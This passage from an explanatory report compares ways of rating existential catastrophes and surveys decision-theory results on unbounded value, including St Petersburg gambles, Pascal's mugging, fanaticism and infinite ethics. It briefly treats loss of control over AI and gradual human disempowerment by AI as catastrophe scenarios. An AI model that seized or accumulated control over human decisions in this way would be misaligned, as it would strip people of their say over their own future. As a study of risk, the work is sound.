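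Some people also reject counting lives that never begin, because they think someone who never exists can't be harmed. On their view extinction stays near 9.9, plus whatever loss it means to the people who die. Bostrom does count these lives. Even with the lowest estimate, 10^16, cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save, on average, 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives, or 100 million. This reasoning leads Bostrom to "maxipok", a rule that gives priority to avoiding existential catastrophe.

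### Outcomes worse than extinction

Even 10^52 missing lives may not be the worst possible outcome, because a future could also contain lives that are worse than not existing. Researchers call the risks of such futures suffering risks, or s-risks. In a 2017 talk, Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute, defined them as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. For example, if digital minds can suffer, someone might create them in enormous numbers and treat them badly. On Bostrom's 2013 grid, such a future belongs where the two bracketed steps meet, at cosmic scope and hellish severity.

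A scale whose last level is extinction has to give this future the same rating as extinction, and that can reverse a decision. Take the utility scale from the start of the report, with extinction at 0 and a galaxy of flourishing people at 100. Suppose somebody would be indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble with a 90% chance of the good galaxy and a 10% chance of a galaxy of suffering. The gamble must then be worth 0, so the galaxy of suffering must be worth −900:

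0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−900) = 0.

Now suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of the good galaxy, which is worth 80. A safety project would change the chances to 15% for extinction, 84% for the good galaxy and 1% for the galaxy of suffering. With suffering at −900, the new prospect is worth

0.84 × 100 + 0.01 × (−900) = 75,

so this person should reject the project. If the scale stops at extinction and rates the suffering at 0 as well, the same project is worth 84 and looks like an improvement.

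The repair is simple as long as the suffering is finite, because utilities can be negative. But the scale then loses its natural bottom. A death toll can't exceed the number of people alive, whereas a terrible future can keep getting worse, with more minds or a longer duration, up to whatever limit physics sets. People will also disagree about the −900. Someone who thinks almost any life is better than none would choose a much less negative number, and someone who cares mostly about preventing suffering would choose a far more negative one.

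### One colour scale for every global risk

The scales so far cover one kind of event or sort outcomes into broad types. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) set out to compare asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI directly. They modelled their scale on the Torino scale but used six colours and rated each type of danger as a whole, whereas the Torino scale rates single objects.

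| Colour | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example | Matching level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | An asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | An extinction-level supervolcano | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | A nuclear war that causes extinction | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
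| Red | 10–100% | Failure to control AI | Rationing and strict economic controls |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis like the Cuban missile crisis | An economy on an extreme war footing |

Most bands span a factor of 100. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that experts can rarely estimate such risks more precisely, and that more precision would seldom change what people should do. An asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. Turchin and Denkenberger limit the red band to a factor of 10 because they want finer resolution for the most serious risks.

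The familiar examples partly serve as a reference point, as the background rate does for asteroids. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of an extinction-level impact at about one in a million per century. A 10% chance of extinction from AI would be 100,000 times as large, or +5 on a scale like Palermo's. This helps people compare AI with asteroids, but someone must first estimate the chance of extinction from AI.

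#### How the colours change

A risk's probability sets its starting colour. Experts may then adjust the colour for how urgent and how large the risk is, how easily people could prevent it, and whether it makes other disasters more likely. For instance, a risk might move up one colour if people would have to act within about five years. The Sun is practically certain to become a red giant, but this risk stays white because it is so far in the future.

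The adjustment for size works by asking how likely a smaller disaster is to end in extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate at least a 1% chance for any global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills a billion people or about a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance for a collapse of civilisation. They give natural pandemics, full-scale nuclear war, synthetic biology and misaligned AI the same probability this century, 1 to 10%, but not the same colour:

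- For a natural pandemic that causes a global catastrophe, a 1% chance of extinction afterwards brings the total down to 0.01–0.1%, which is yellow.
- For a nuclear war that causes civilisation to collapse, a 10% chance of extinction brings it to 0.1–1%, which is orange.
- Synthetic biology threatens extinction directly, so it keeps its 1–10% and is also orange.
- Misaligned AI would be orange too on these figures, but the authors make it red.

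Turchin and Denkenberger count AI as a larger disaster because it could destroy all life on Earth, not just humanity. But they give no number for how much worse that is, so the calculation that explains the other three colours doesn't explain AI's. Their other reason is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown, while the effort needed to prevent one is clear. When they announced the scale on an online forum, they said that in such cases the required level of prevention can stand in for the probability. This is circular if the colour is supposed to help governments decide how much effort to make. A reader who sees red also can't tell whether Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI catastrophe is likely, enormous, urgent or all three.

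The paper would move AI to purple, the category above red, if we could be sure that strong AI would arrive within 100 years and would probably turn out badly. Purple is the top category for urgency, so the scale can show that a disaster is close but not how much of the future it would destroy.

#### What readers objected to

One reader of the forum post wondered why global warming counted as only a medium risk when it seems likely to cause serious problems this century. The authors replied by distinguishing runaway warming, which they think people underestimate, from a gradual rise of 2 to 6 degrees. The total harm from a gradual rise could be very large, but they wanted to reserve "global catastrophe" for something more like a single event, since otherwise cancer would also qualify. Another reader suggested rating the famines that climate change might cause instead of climate change itself.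 That would be tidier, but the same rule would make it hard to rate a superintelligence that slowly takes over human decisions without any single disaster.

Readers also questioned how much destruction the chart attributed to AI. An early version on the forum suggested that AI would kill only humans, which the authors corrected to all life on Earth. One reader thought AI might destroy every civilisation in the visible universe, especially if ours is the only one. The authors replied that AI could wipe out young or potential civilisations elsewhere, but mature ones would have their own AI to resist it. They consider vacuum collapse, a hypothetical physics disaster that would spread through the universe at the speed of light, even worse than bad AI.

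They added that this holds only if the future would otherwise be good on balance. If most future lives would be miserable, destroying more of the universe would prevent more suffering, and the order at the top of the scale would reverse. The scale avoids this problem by leaving out futures of astronomical suffering. Turchin and Denkenberger consider suffering and lost potential too hard to measure, and they note that even ageing might count as terrible on both measures. Extinction is easier to define, but a scale that leaves out the other outcomes can't help anyone choose between them and extinction.

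### Several endpoints and one budget

A more recent paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), describes existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints instead of using a single scale. Sienicki and Sienicki ask three questions about a future, which are whether humans survive, whether civilisation can keep or rebuild what it needs, and whether people have a meaningful say in where civilisation goes. Permanent failure in any of these can be an existential catastrophe. The three answers need not share a scale, and Sienicki and Sienicki state that the answers don't add up to a measure of severity.

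A death count would not show whether people still control their future or can recover from a disaster. A large, healthy and prosperous population might have lost all control over its future, while a disaster with an extraordinary death toll might leave survivors who can rebuild. Extinction and disempowerment also come about in different ways. Because people live all over the world under different conditions, a disaster that wrecked global institutions would not cause extinction unless something also killed every survivor. Disempowerment may not begin with a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they had no realistic way to take control back.

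Keeping the endpoints separate therefore makes it harder to pass off evidence for one as evidence for another. It also makes clear that even a very long collapse doesn't prove an irreversible one, since a society that hasn't recovered after a century may still recover later.

Sienicki and Sienicki do combine the endpoints into a single number, the probability that at least one of them happens, which anyone could use to compare policies. But this number gives a comfortable life without power the same weight as extinction, so it wouldn't change if a policy replaced one with the other.

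The case for a common scale is that governments may pay for protection against smaller catastrophes and extinction from the same funds, as Turchin and Denkenberger point out. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would lower the chance of extinction from 3% to 2%, and the second would lower the chance of permanent disempowerment from 10% to 7%. If the two outcomes don't overlap and the government wants to prevent the most expected loss, it should choose the first programme only if extinction is more than three times as bad as disempowerment. The government has to make this judgement even if it refuses to put the two outcomes on one scale, because it still has to choose a programme.

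The judgement can be rough, though. Suppose everyone agrees that extinction is between 2 and 10 times as bad as disempowerment. They should all prefer cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point to cutting the chance of disempowerment by one point, but prefer cutting the chance of disempowerment by 20 points to either. They could disagree only about choices in between, such as one point of extinction against three of disempowerment. A government could keep the three endpoints separate when it collects evidence and apply a range of weights when it decides how to spend money.

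This works only if people can agree on a range. Someone who thinks life under wise and generous machines would be no loss gives disempowerment a badness of zero, so no finite number can express how many times worse extinction is. Someone who expects the machines to be cruel may think disempowerment is worse than extinction. "Disempowerment" covers both futures, so people would have to say which one they mean before weighing it against extinction.

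## Mathematical results on value without an upper limit

Any scale that ends at extinction, or at the death of everybody alive, has no level for some futures. Utilities avoid this problem because there is always a higher number and a lower one. But if the value of a future has no upper limit, using utilities to compare gambles causes problems.

### When a scale of utilities exists

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit a scale of utilities. A person's preferences between prospects have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

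- Completeness: given any two prospects, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if both gambles give the same thing the rest of the time. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

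If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, we can give each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Continuity let us place the office tool at 60 earlier, between extinction at 0 and a flourishing galaxy at 100, because it guarantees that any outcome between those two is exactly as good as some gamble on them.

For an outcome better than the galaxy, we turn the comparison round. Suppose a person would be indifferent between the galaxy for certain and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of some far larger future and extinction otherwise. If the larger future has utility u, then

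(1/1,000) × u + (999/1,000) × 0 = 100,

so u is 100,000. A future beyond the upper reference outcome is therefore not off the scale. It just gets a larger number.

The method fails if one outcome is infinitely better than another. Suppose the person would give up the galaxy for any chance of the larger future, however small. If one in a billion is enough, the larger future must be worth more than 100 billion. If one in a trillion is enough, it must be worth more than 100 trillion, and so on, so no finite number is high enough. This violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between the larger future and extinction is as good as the galaxy without being better. Any gamble with some chance of the larger future is better than the galaxy, and a gamble with no such chance is certain extinction, which is worse. People who would refuse any risk of extinction, however small, to improve a decent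 world also violate continuity. Such preferences may still be orderly. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) represents preferences of this kind by sequences of numbers, which we compare one place at a time, like the letters of words in a dictionary.

Calling one outcome "infinitely better" than another means that any chance of it, however small, is worth giving up the other for. People can check this against their own choices. Someone who calls a superintelligent utopia infinitely valuable, but wouldn't give up a good and secure life for a one in a trillion chance of it, doesn't rate it that way.

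### The St Petersburg gamble

Value is unbounded, or has no upper limit, if for every finite amount some outcome is worth more. This is possible even if every outcome has a finite value. In that case, any gamble with finitely many outcomes has a finite expected value, because a sum of finitely many finite numbers is finite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only such gambles.

The standard example of a gamble with infinitely many outcomes is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on flip number n, which has a probability of 1/2^n, the prize is worth 2^n. The expected value is

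(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. Yet half the time the prize is worth only 2, and the chance of a prize worth more than 1,000 is 1 in 512.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows that no outcome, whether its value is finite or infinite, can be worth exactly as much as the gamble, even if we invent new kinds of infinite number. If the gamble paid nothing after flip n, its expected value would be exactly n. The full gamble always pays at least as much and sometimes more, so it is worth more than any finite amount. But it is certain to pay a finite amount, so anything better than every finite prize is also better than the gamble.

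Russell and Isaacs also show how the gamble leads to a foolish choice. Lin, who values every dollar equally, has a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg gamble and to add $100. Lin spends $50 on a round trip to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has been decided and pays $16. Her own ticket is still undecided, so to her it is worth more than any finite sum, including the $116 she would get by swapping. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid, so the trip was bound to be a waste.

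Lin has violated what Russell and Isaacs call the countable sure-thing principle. Suppose a question has a finite or infinite list of possible answers. If you would find one option at least as good as another whichever answer you got, you should find it at least as good before you ask. Decision theorists widely accept the principle for finite lists, and the usual arguments for it, such as avoiding trips like Lin's, apply equally well to infinite ones. These arguments won't persuade anyone who rejects the finite version, as some theorists of risk aversion do.

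### Why Savage's axioms put a limit on utility

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage went further than von Neumann and Morgenstern by deriving a person's probabilities as well as their utilities from preferences between acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and Savage allowed any such assignment, including ones with infinitely many outcomes. To handle those, he needed a further axiom. Roughly, if one act is better than every outcome another act could have, it is at least as good as that other act.

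If utility is unbounded, Savage's further axiom contradicts the others. Let X be the St Petersburg gamble, and let Y be the same gamble except that it pays 4 instead of 2 if the first flip is heads. Y must be better than X, since it pays more half the time and the same otherwise. But X is better than any finite prize, and Y can only pay finite prizes, so by the further axiom X is at least as good as Y. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to rule out St Petersburg gambles. In Savage's framework, such a gamble exists whenever its prizes do, so the prizes can't exist, and utility must have an upper limit. The same argument in reverse shows that it must also have a lower limit.

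This doesn't prove that the value of a future is limited, because one can reject Savage's axioms instead. The online essay *Utility need not be bounded* accepts that the limit follows from them but treats it as a flaw, and proposes new axioms that produce utilities in the same way without forcing a limit. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, also removes the limit, in a framework that covers gambles with a finite expected value, which the St Petersburg gamble doesn't have. The limit therefore comes from a rule about how to treat infinite gambles, and can be derived without examining what makes a future good.

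### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of eternal happiness is worth more than everything a person could have on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, found in 2007 that finite rewards can lead to much the same conclusion, and Bostrom later turned the case into a dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging".

An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and give you, by magic, 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Suppose you put the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion. The expected gain is

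10^−15 × 10^18 = 1,000 happy days,

which is worth more than most wallets. If you are more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. If your utility has an upper limit, larger promises eventually add almost nothing and you can keep the wallet. If it has no limit, you can keep the wallet only if your disbelief grows at least as fast as the promises do.

Most people would say that it does, since a bigger promise is harder to believe. But a short description can name an enormous number, and reasoners who favour simple hypotheses can't treat every short description as wildly improbable. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for one important class of reasoners, disbelief can't keep up. The reasoner faces an unknown environment, which takes an action and returns a result, and both are whole numbers. The theorem has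 three conditions:

- The reasoner's hypotheses include every computable rule that gives a result for every action and fits the finitely many results seen so far. A rule is computable if some program can carry it out.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability. The probabilities needn't be computable, but there must be a computable function that takes the number of a program in a standard list and returns a positive lower limit on the probability of that program's rule.
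- Utility depends on the result, and its size, ignoring the sign, is always at least that of some computable function which is itself unbounded.

If all three hold, the expected utility of every untried action fails to converge. A computable utility function therefore gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof pairs each program that produces a large number with a partner program. The partner reproduces all the evidence so far and then, for the new action, returns a result with at least that much utility. The lower limit on the partner's probability shrinks at a computable rate as we go down the list of programs. The largest number that any of the first n programs produces is a "busy beaver" function of n, and such functions overtake every computable function infinitely many times. So infinitely many hypotheses have a utility larger, in absolute value, than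 one divided by their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the sum or subtracts at least 1, so the sum can't settle on a finite value.

People can avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out some hypotheses from the start. In the online discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant tries to refute the theorem by choosing which worlds count as possible. Another replies that this violates the first condition, which requires every computable rule that fits the evidence to have a nonzero probability. This leaves open whether a reasoner may give a possible world a probability of exactly zero.

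A sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result from single actions to whole policies. It applies to agents such as AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal AI that considers every computable environment. The agent's utility depends on its entire stream of perceptions. Suppose that, for any level of utility, some finite stretch of experience compatible with what the agent has already seen would guarantee at least that much, and that a program can recognise the guarantee. Then every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is undefined for every policy. An ideal machine with such a utility function could not use expected utility to choose between policies.

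De Blanc admits that the theorem's weakest assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions, as if people cared about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. When people rate a future, they usually care about what happens in it, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to their ratings. It also doesn't cover every unbounded utility function. For example, if an agent's utility is the length of the shortest program that produces its perceptions, that utility has no upper limit and isn't computable, but its expected value is finite for every policy. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

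### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that gambles with finitely many outcomes cause problems too, even for people who reject expected utility, so ignoring infinite gambles is not enough. In their example, you are about to die, but you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

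| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, but anyone who makes all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. All three ways to respond are unattractive.

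You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This view is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It is the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, having that probability of getting some larger finite good is better than getting the smaller good for sure.

You can refuse one of the trades. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. At some point you would turn down a slightly smaller chance of a larger prize, however large the prize became. If you maximise expected utility, you are timid about a kind of good exactly when the utility you get from it has an upper limit. For example, suppose t years of happy life have a utility of t/(t + 100), which never reaches 1. After five trades the ticket offers 100,000 years with probability 0.99501, and its expected utility is

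0.99501 × 100,000/100,100 ≈ 0.994016.

The sixth trade would lower the probability to 0.994015. No number of years has a utility above 1, so the trade could be worth at most 0.994015, and you would keep your 100,000 years even if the devil offered a trillion trillion years.

Another option is to deny transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this view, though they think readers could reasonably become more confident in it.

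The argument works with any numbers, as long as some increase in the prize can always outweigh a small enough fall in its probability. A chain of such trades then leads from a certain prize to a larger prize at any probability above zero. By transitivity, the larger prize at that probability is better than the certain one.

#### What refusing a trade commits people to

Timidity can have implausible consequences, though it sounds like common sense. For example, a raffle might offer a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers a version that, when activated, has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves 999. This seems clearly better. The next version has the same odds, but saves 100,000 lives or 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives or nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original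 raffle, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. But then at least one of the changes wasn't an improvement, even though each risked only a single life for a tenfold gain.

Timidity also makes choices depend on places that nobody can affect. If the value of the whole universe has an upper limit and distant galaxies already contain a great many flourishing people, that value may be so close to the limit that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this impossible to accept.

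Timidity can still favor long shots. In another of their cases, the citizens of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that their ancestors hid terrible times. They can choose an option that benefits everyone alive if the records are right, or one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If value has an upper limit, the second option may be better, because the world is already near the limit if the records are right, and further benefits would hardly count.

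These cases concern good outcomes. For bad ones, an agent who maximises expected utility avoids fanaticism only if there is a limit to how bad things can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than an upper limit, since further years of misery don't seem to get less bad as they add up. This matters for the futures of astronomical suffering that many catastrophe scales leave out. A person could consistently put an upper limit on the scale and no lower one, but would then be fanatical about avoiding tiny chances of vast suffering.

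#### What accepting every trade commits people to

Fanatics must reject at least one of two principles that seem beyond dispute. The first is that a prospect that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens is at least as good. The second is that a prospect that is better than every possible outcome of another is better than that other prospect. For any prize, a fanatic can find a larger one that is better even at half the probability. An endless series of these prizes makes a St Petersburg gamble, which is better than each of its own possible outcomes. The second principle then implies that the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

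Fanatics who think infinite value is possible face a further problem. If a large enough finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize makes any chance above zero worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. They can use their resources to build a magnificent finite utopia or to search for a way to create infinite value. Fanatics would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue even as it kept failing, because they would never be certain it was hopeless.

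People who are unsure whether to be fanatics may still end up acting as fanatics. Suppose they maximise expected utility, treat uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts, and follow the theories whenever all of them agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on every theory they take at all seriously. If one theory puts no upper limit on the value of additional lives and none of the others counts those lives as bad, the sum has no upper limit either. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty in this way.

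### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Few philosophers have defended fanaticism except as a consequence of expected value theory. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that people should accept fanaticism even if they reject that theory. It starts with a hard case in which you can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

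Wilkinson responds to the objection that this is absurd by arguing that human intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the case against fanaticism but don't directly support fanaticism, since people can misjudge a 1% risk and still be right to ignore a risk of 1 in 10^100.

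One of Wilkinson's positive arguments concerns the size of the stakes. Suppose you think that saving 1,000 lives for certain is at least as good as a one in a billion chance of saving any number of lives. Unless you also prefer saving one life for certain to every such long shot, there is some number N for which a one in a billion chance of saving N lives is better than saving one life. If you multiply both sides by 1,000, a one in a billion chance of saving 1,000 × N lives ought to be better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. But you have already denied this, so your ranking has changed only because the numbers are bigger.

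You could avoid the inconsistency by saying that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a sure good, however small. But this implies that somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds this at least as absurd.

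The argument is strongest if every additional life adds the same amount of value, as Wilkinson assumes. People who think value has an upper limit will say the size of the stakes should matter, because a thousand lives bring the world closer to the limit than one does.

His last argument is about uncertainty. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than a safe option. But if we are uncertain enough about how much value there was in, say, the ancient Indus Valley, the long shot can give a higher chance of reaching some levels of total value and at least as high a chance of reaching all the others, which seems to make it better overall. If years of archaeology then told us exactly what life in the valley had been like, we would go back to thinking the long shot was no better, whatever the findings. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to hold a view that we already know we would drop if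 we learned more.

### Russell's objections

The complaint about archaeology rests on a principle much like the one that Lin broke: if an option would not be better no matter what we learned, it is not better now. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, points out that fanatics can't use this principle, because fanaticism creates St Petersburg gambles, which violate it. If one of two separate gambles of this kind has slightly larger prizes, it is better overall. But once we know its outcome, whatever that is, it is worse than the other gamble, which is still undecided. So Wilkinson's premises contradict one another, and two of them together imply that fanaticism is false.

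Beckstead and Thomas's point about distant galaxies meets a similar objection. Behind it is a principle called separability, that what happens in distant places should never affect which of two options is better here. Russell shows that this can't be right in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Let w be the number that comes up in a St Petersburg gamble, so w is 2, 4, 8 and so on, and consider three ways of creating happy lives:

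- Lottery W creates w lives.
- Lottery X flips one more coin. It creates 1 life on heads and 2w − 1 lives on tails.
- Lottery Y uses the same extra coin the other way round, creating 2w − 1 lives on heads and 1 on tails.

X has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7, while W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8. So W is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. By separability, running W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than running X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create

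1 + (2w − 1) = 2w lives,

which is exactly what the two copies of W create.

The construction comes from *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. They drew a different lesson from it, that two gambles offering the same prizes with the same probabilities needn't be equally good. Russell finds it hard to see what besides the prizes and their probabilities could matter when coin flips decide everything.

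Neither objection refutes fanaticism. Russell proves that separability supports it, given some further assumptions, when the principle is limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The full principle, with other assumptions, rules fanaticism out. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, but his results remove much of its appeal, because people often want an unlimited scale in order to keep simple general principles like separability, which they can't do once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

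### Infinite worlds

Physics may not limit how much value there can be. Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives is finite, but nobody can be certain that the physics behind such estimates is right, and Beckstead and Thomas accept that infinite value is possible given what cosmologists know today. For a fanatic, even a slight chance of infinite value determines every choice.

The universe may also be infinite already. Bostrom explored this possibility in a paper called "Infinite Ethics". If infinitely many people are living good lives somewhere, the total value of the world is infinite, and adding a million more good lives leaves it unchanged:

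∞ + 1,000,000 = ∞.

If there is also an infinite amount of suffering, the total is ∞ − ∞, which has no definite value. Either way, nothing that finite beings do with finite resources can change the total. Someone who rates futures only by total value would have to say it makes no difference whether humanity flourishes or dies out.

Most people would conclude that we shouldn't compare totals. If two infinite worlds are identical except that one person is happier in the second, the second is surely better even though the totals are the same. But such comparisons don't always give an answer. Russell cites a proof by the philosopher Amanda Askell that no complete ranking of worlds with infinite populations can satisfy two modest principles. One is that a world that is better for everybody is better overall, and the other is that comparisons shouldn't depend on who has which life.

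A simple example, which uses a slightly stronger form of the first principle, shows how they conflict. Suppose there are three endless groups of people, the reds, the blues and the greens. In world A only the reds are happy, and in world B only the blues are. Assume that A is at least as good as B. If it doesn't matter who has which life, this should still hold after we rearrange everybody in the same way in both worlds. We move the reds into the blues' places, and the blues into the reds' places plus one green place. The greens fill the remaining green places, which is possible because there are endlessly many. This turns A into B, and B into A with one extra happy person. So B is at least as good as A with one extra happy person, which makes B better than A and contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out that B is at least as good as A, so neither world is better and they aren't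 equally good.

Finite outcomes are much easier to rank, even if there is no limit to how good they can get. The prizes in the St Petersburg gamble have a clear order, as do the years of life that the devil offers, and only the ranking of the gambles is disputed. We can fit an unlimited range of positive values between 0 and 1 without changing their order by replacing each value v with v/(1 + v), so that 9 and 99 become 0.9 and 0.99. But this can change the order of gambles. A 50% chance of the better outcome, with nothing otherwise, is worth more than a certain 9 on the old scale (49.5 against 9) but less on the new one (0.495 against 0.9). Two people could therefore rank every finite future that superintelligence might bring in the same order and still disagree about which risks are worth taking to reach the best ones.

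## Ways to rank outcomes when value may be unlimited

Philosophers have proposed several ways to rank futures whose value may have no limit, and one choice brings out how they differ. A safe option guarantees a good future. A long shot has a one in a million chance of leading to a future with a billion times as much happy life, and otherwise humanity dies out. If the good future counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the long shot has an expected value of

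(1/1,000,000) × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,

so expected value favours it by a thousand to one. Anyone who would still choose the good future needs either another way to value the outcomes or another way to treat the probabilities.

### Bounded value functions

The utility function in the example of the devil's trades was bounded. In its general form, an amount v of happy life has a utility of

u(v) = v / (v + k),

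where k is the amount of happy life that takes a future halfway to the limit of 1. If k is 1, the good future has a utility of 0.5 and the enormous one almost 1. The long shot is then worth about one millionth, and the safe option wins easily. If k is a billion, the good future is worth about one billionth and the enormous one 0.5, so the long shot wins by about 500 to 1. The two options are equal when k is about a million.

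The function therefore gives no answer until somebody chooses k, and the only obvious way to choose it is to ask which gambles seem reasonable. That helps people choose consistently, but it can't help them decide whether to take the first gamble.

Happy lives in distant galaxies could undo the repair altogether, according to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose that distant civilisations have 10^15 units of happy life and that k is 1. Adding 1 unit raises the utility by about 10^−30. Adding a billion units raises it by about 10^−21, almost exactly a billion times as much, because the utility curve is nearly straight over such a small change in the total. The long shot is therefore about 1,000 times better again.

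Bad futures make ranking outcomes even harder. In one thought experiment, the whole solar system is about to become a hell, full of long lives of excruciating suffering. A new technology might bring a painless end first, but if it fails, the hell will be ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, people should use the technology only if the chance of failure is below 10%. But if value has a lower limit and the first hell is already near it, the larger one is hardly any worse, and even a 99% chance of failure would be acceptable. Forethought, like Beckstead and Thomas, therefore rejects a lower limit.

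If goodness has a limit, however, good and bad outcomes no longer balance. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. Suppose that one happy solar system already comes close to the best possible score, while a hell gets worse with every star it covers. Then humanity's survival is bad on average if the chance that someone fills the reachable universe with suffering is more than about 1 in 10^22. So a person who adopts an upper limit to avoid reckless gambles on utopia may end up favouring extinction.

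### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another approach changes the probabilities instead of the values. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise they will sometimes make themselves poor, or nearly get themselves killed, for prizes they almost certainly won't get. Nicholas Smith has defended a similar view.

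The long shot's chance of success counts as zero with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, so the safe option wins, but the long shot keeps its full value of 1,000 with a threshold of 1 in 10 million. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists the arbitrariness of the threshold as one of four standard objections to the method. Another is that the method gives either no advice or bad advice when all the options fall below the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who give a possibility a probability of zero will refuse to bet on it at any odds.

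The method's result also depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. A good future could be guaranteed but come in 10 million slightly different versions, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the threshold is 1 in a million and each version counts separately, the method ignores all of them.

Tail discounting avoids this. It orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small share of the probability at each end, perhaps 0.01%, so the number of versions in the middle makes no difference. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either leads back to fanatical choices or makes a person's preferences circular.

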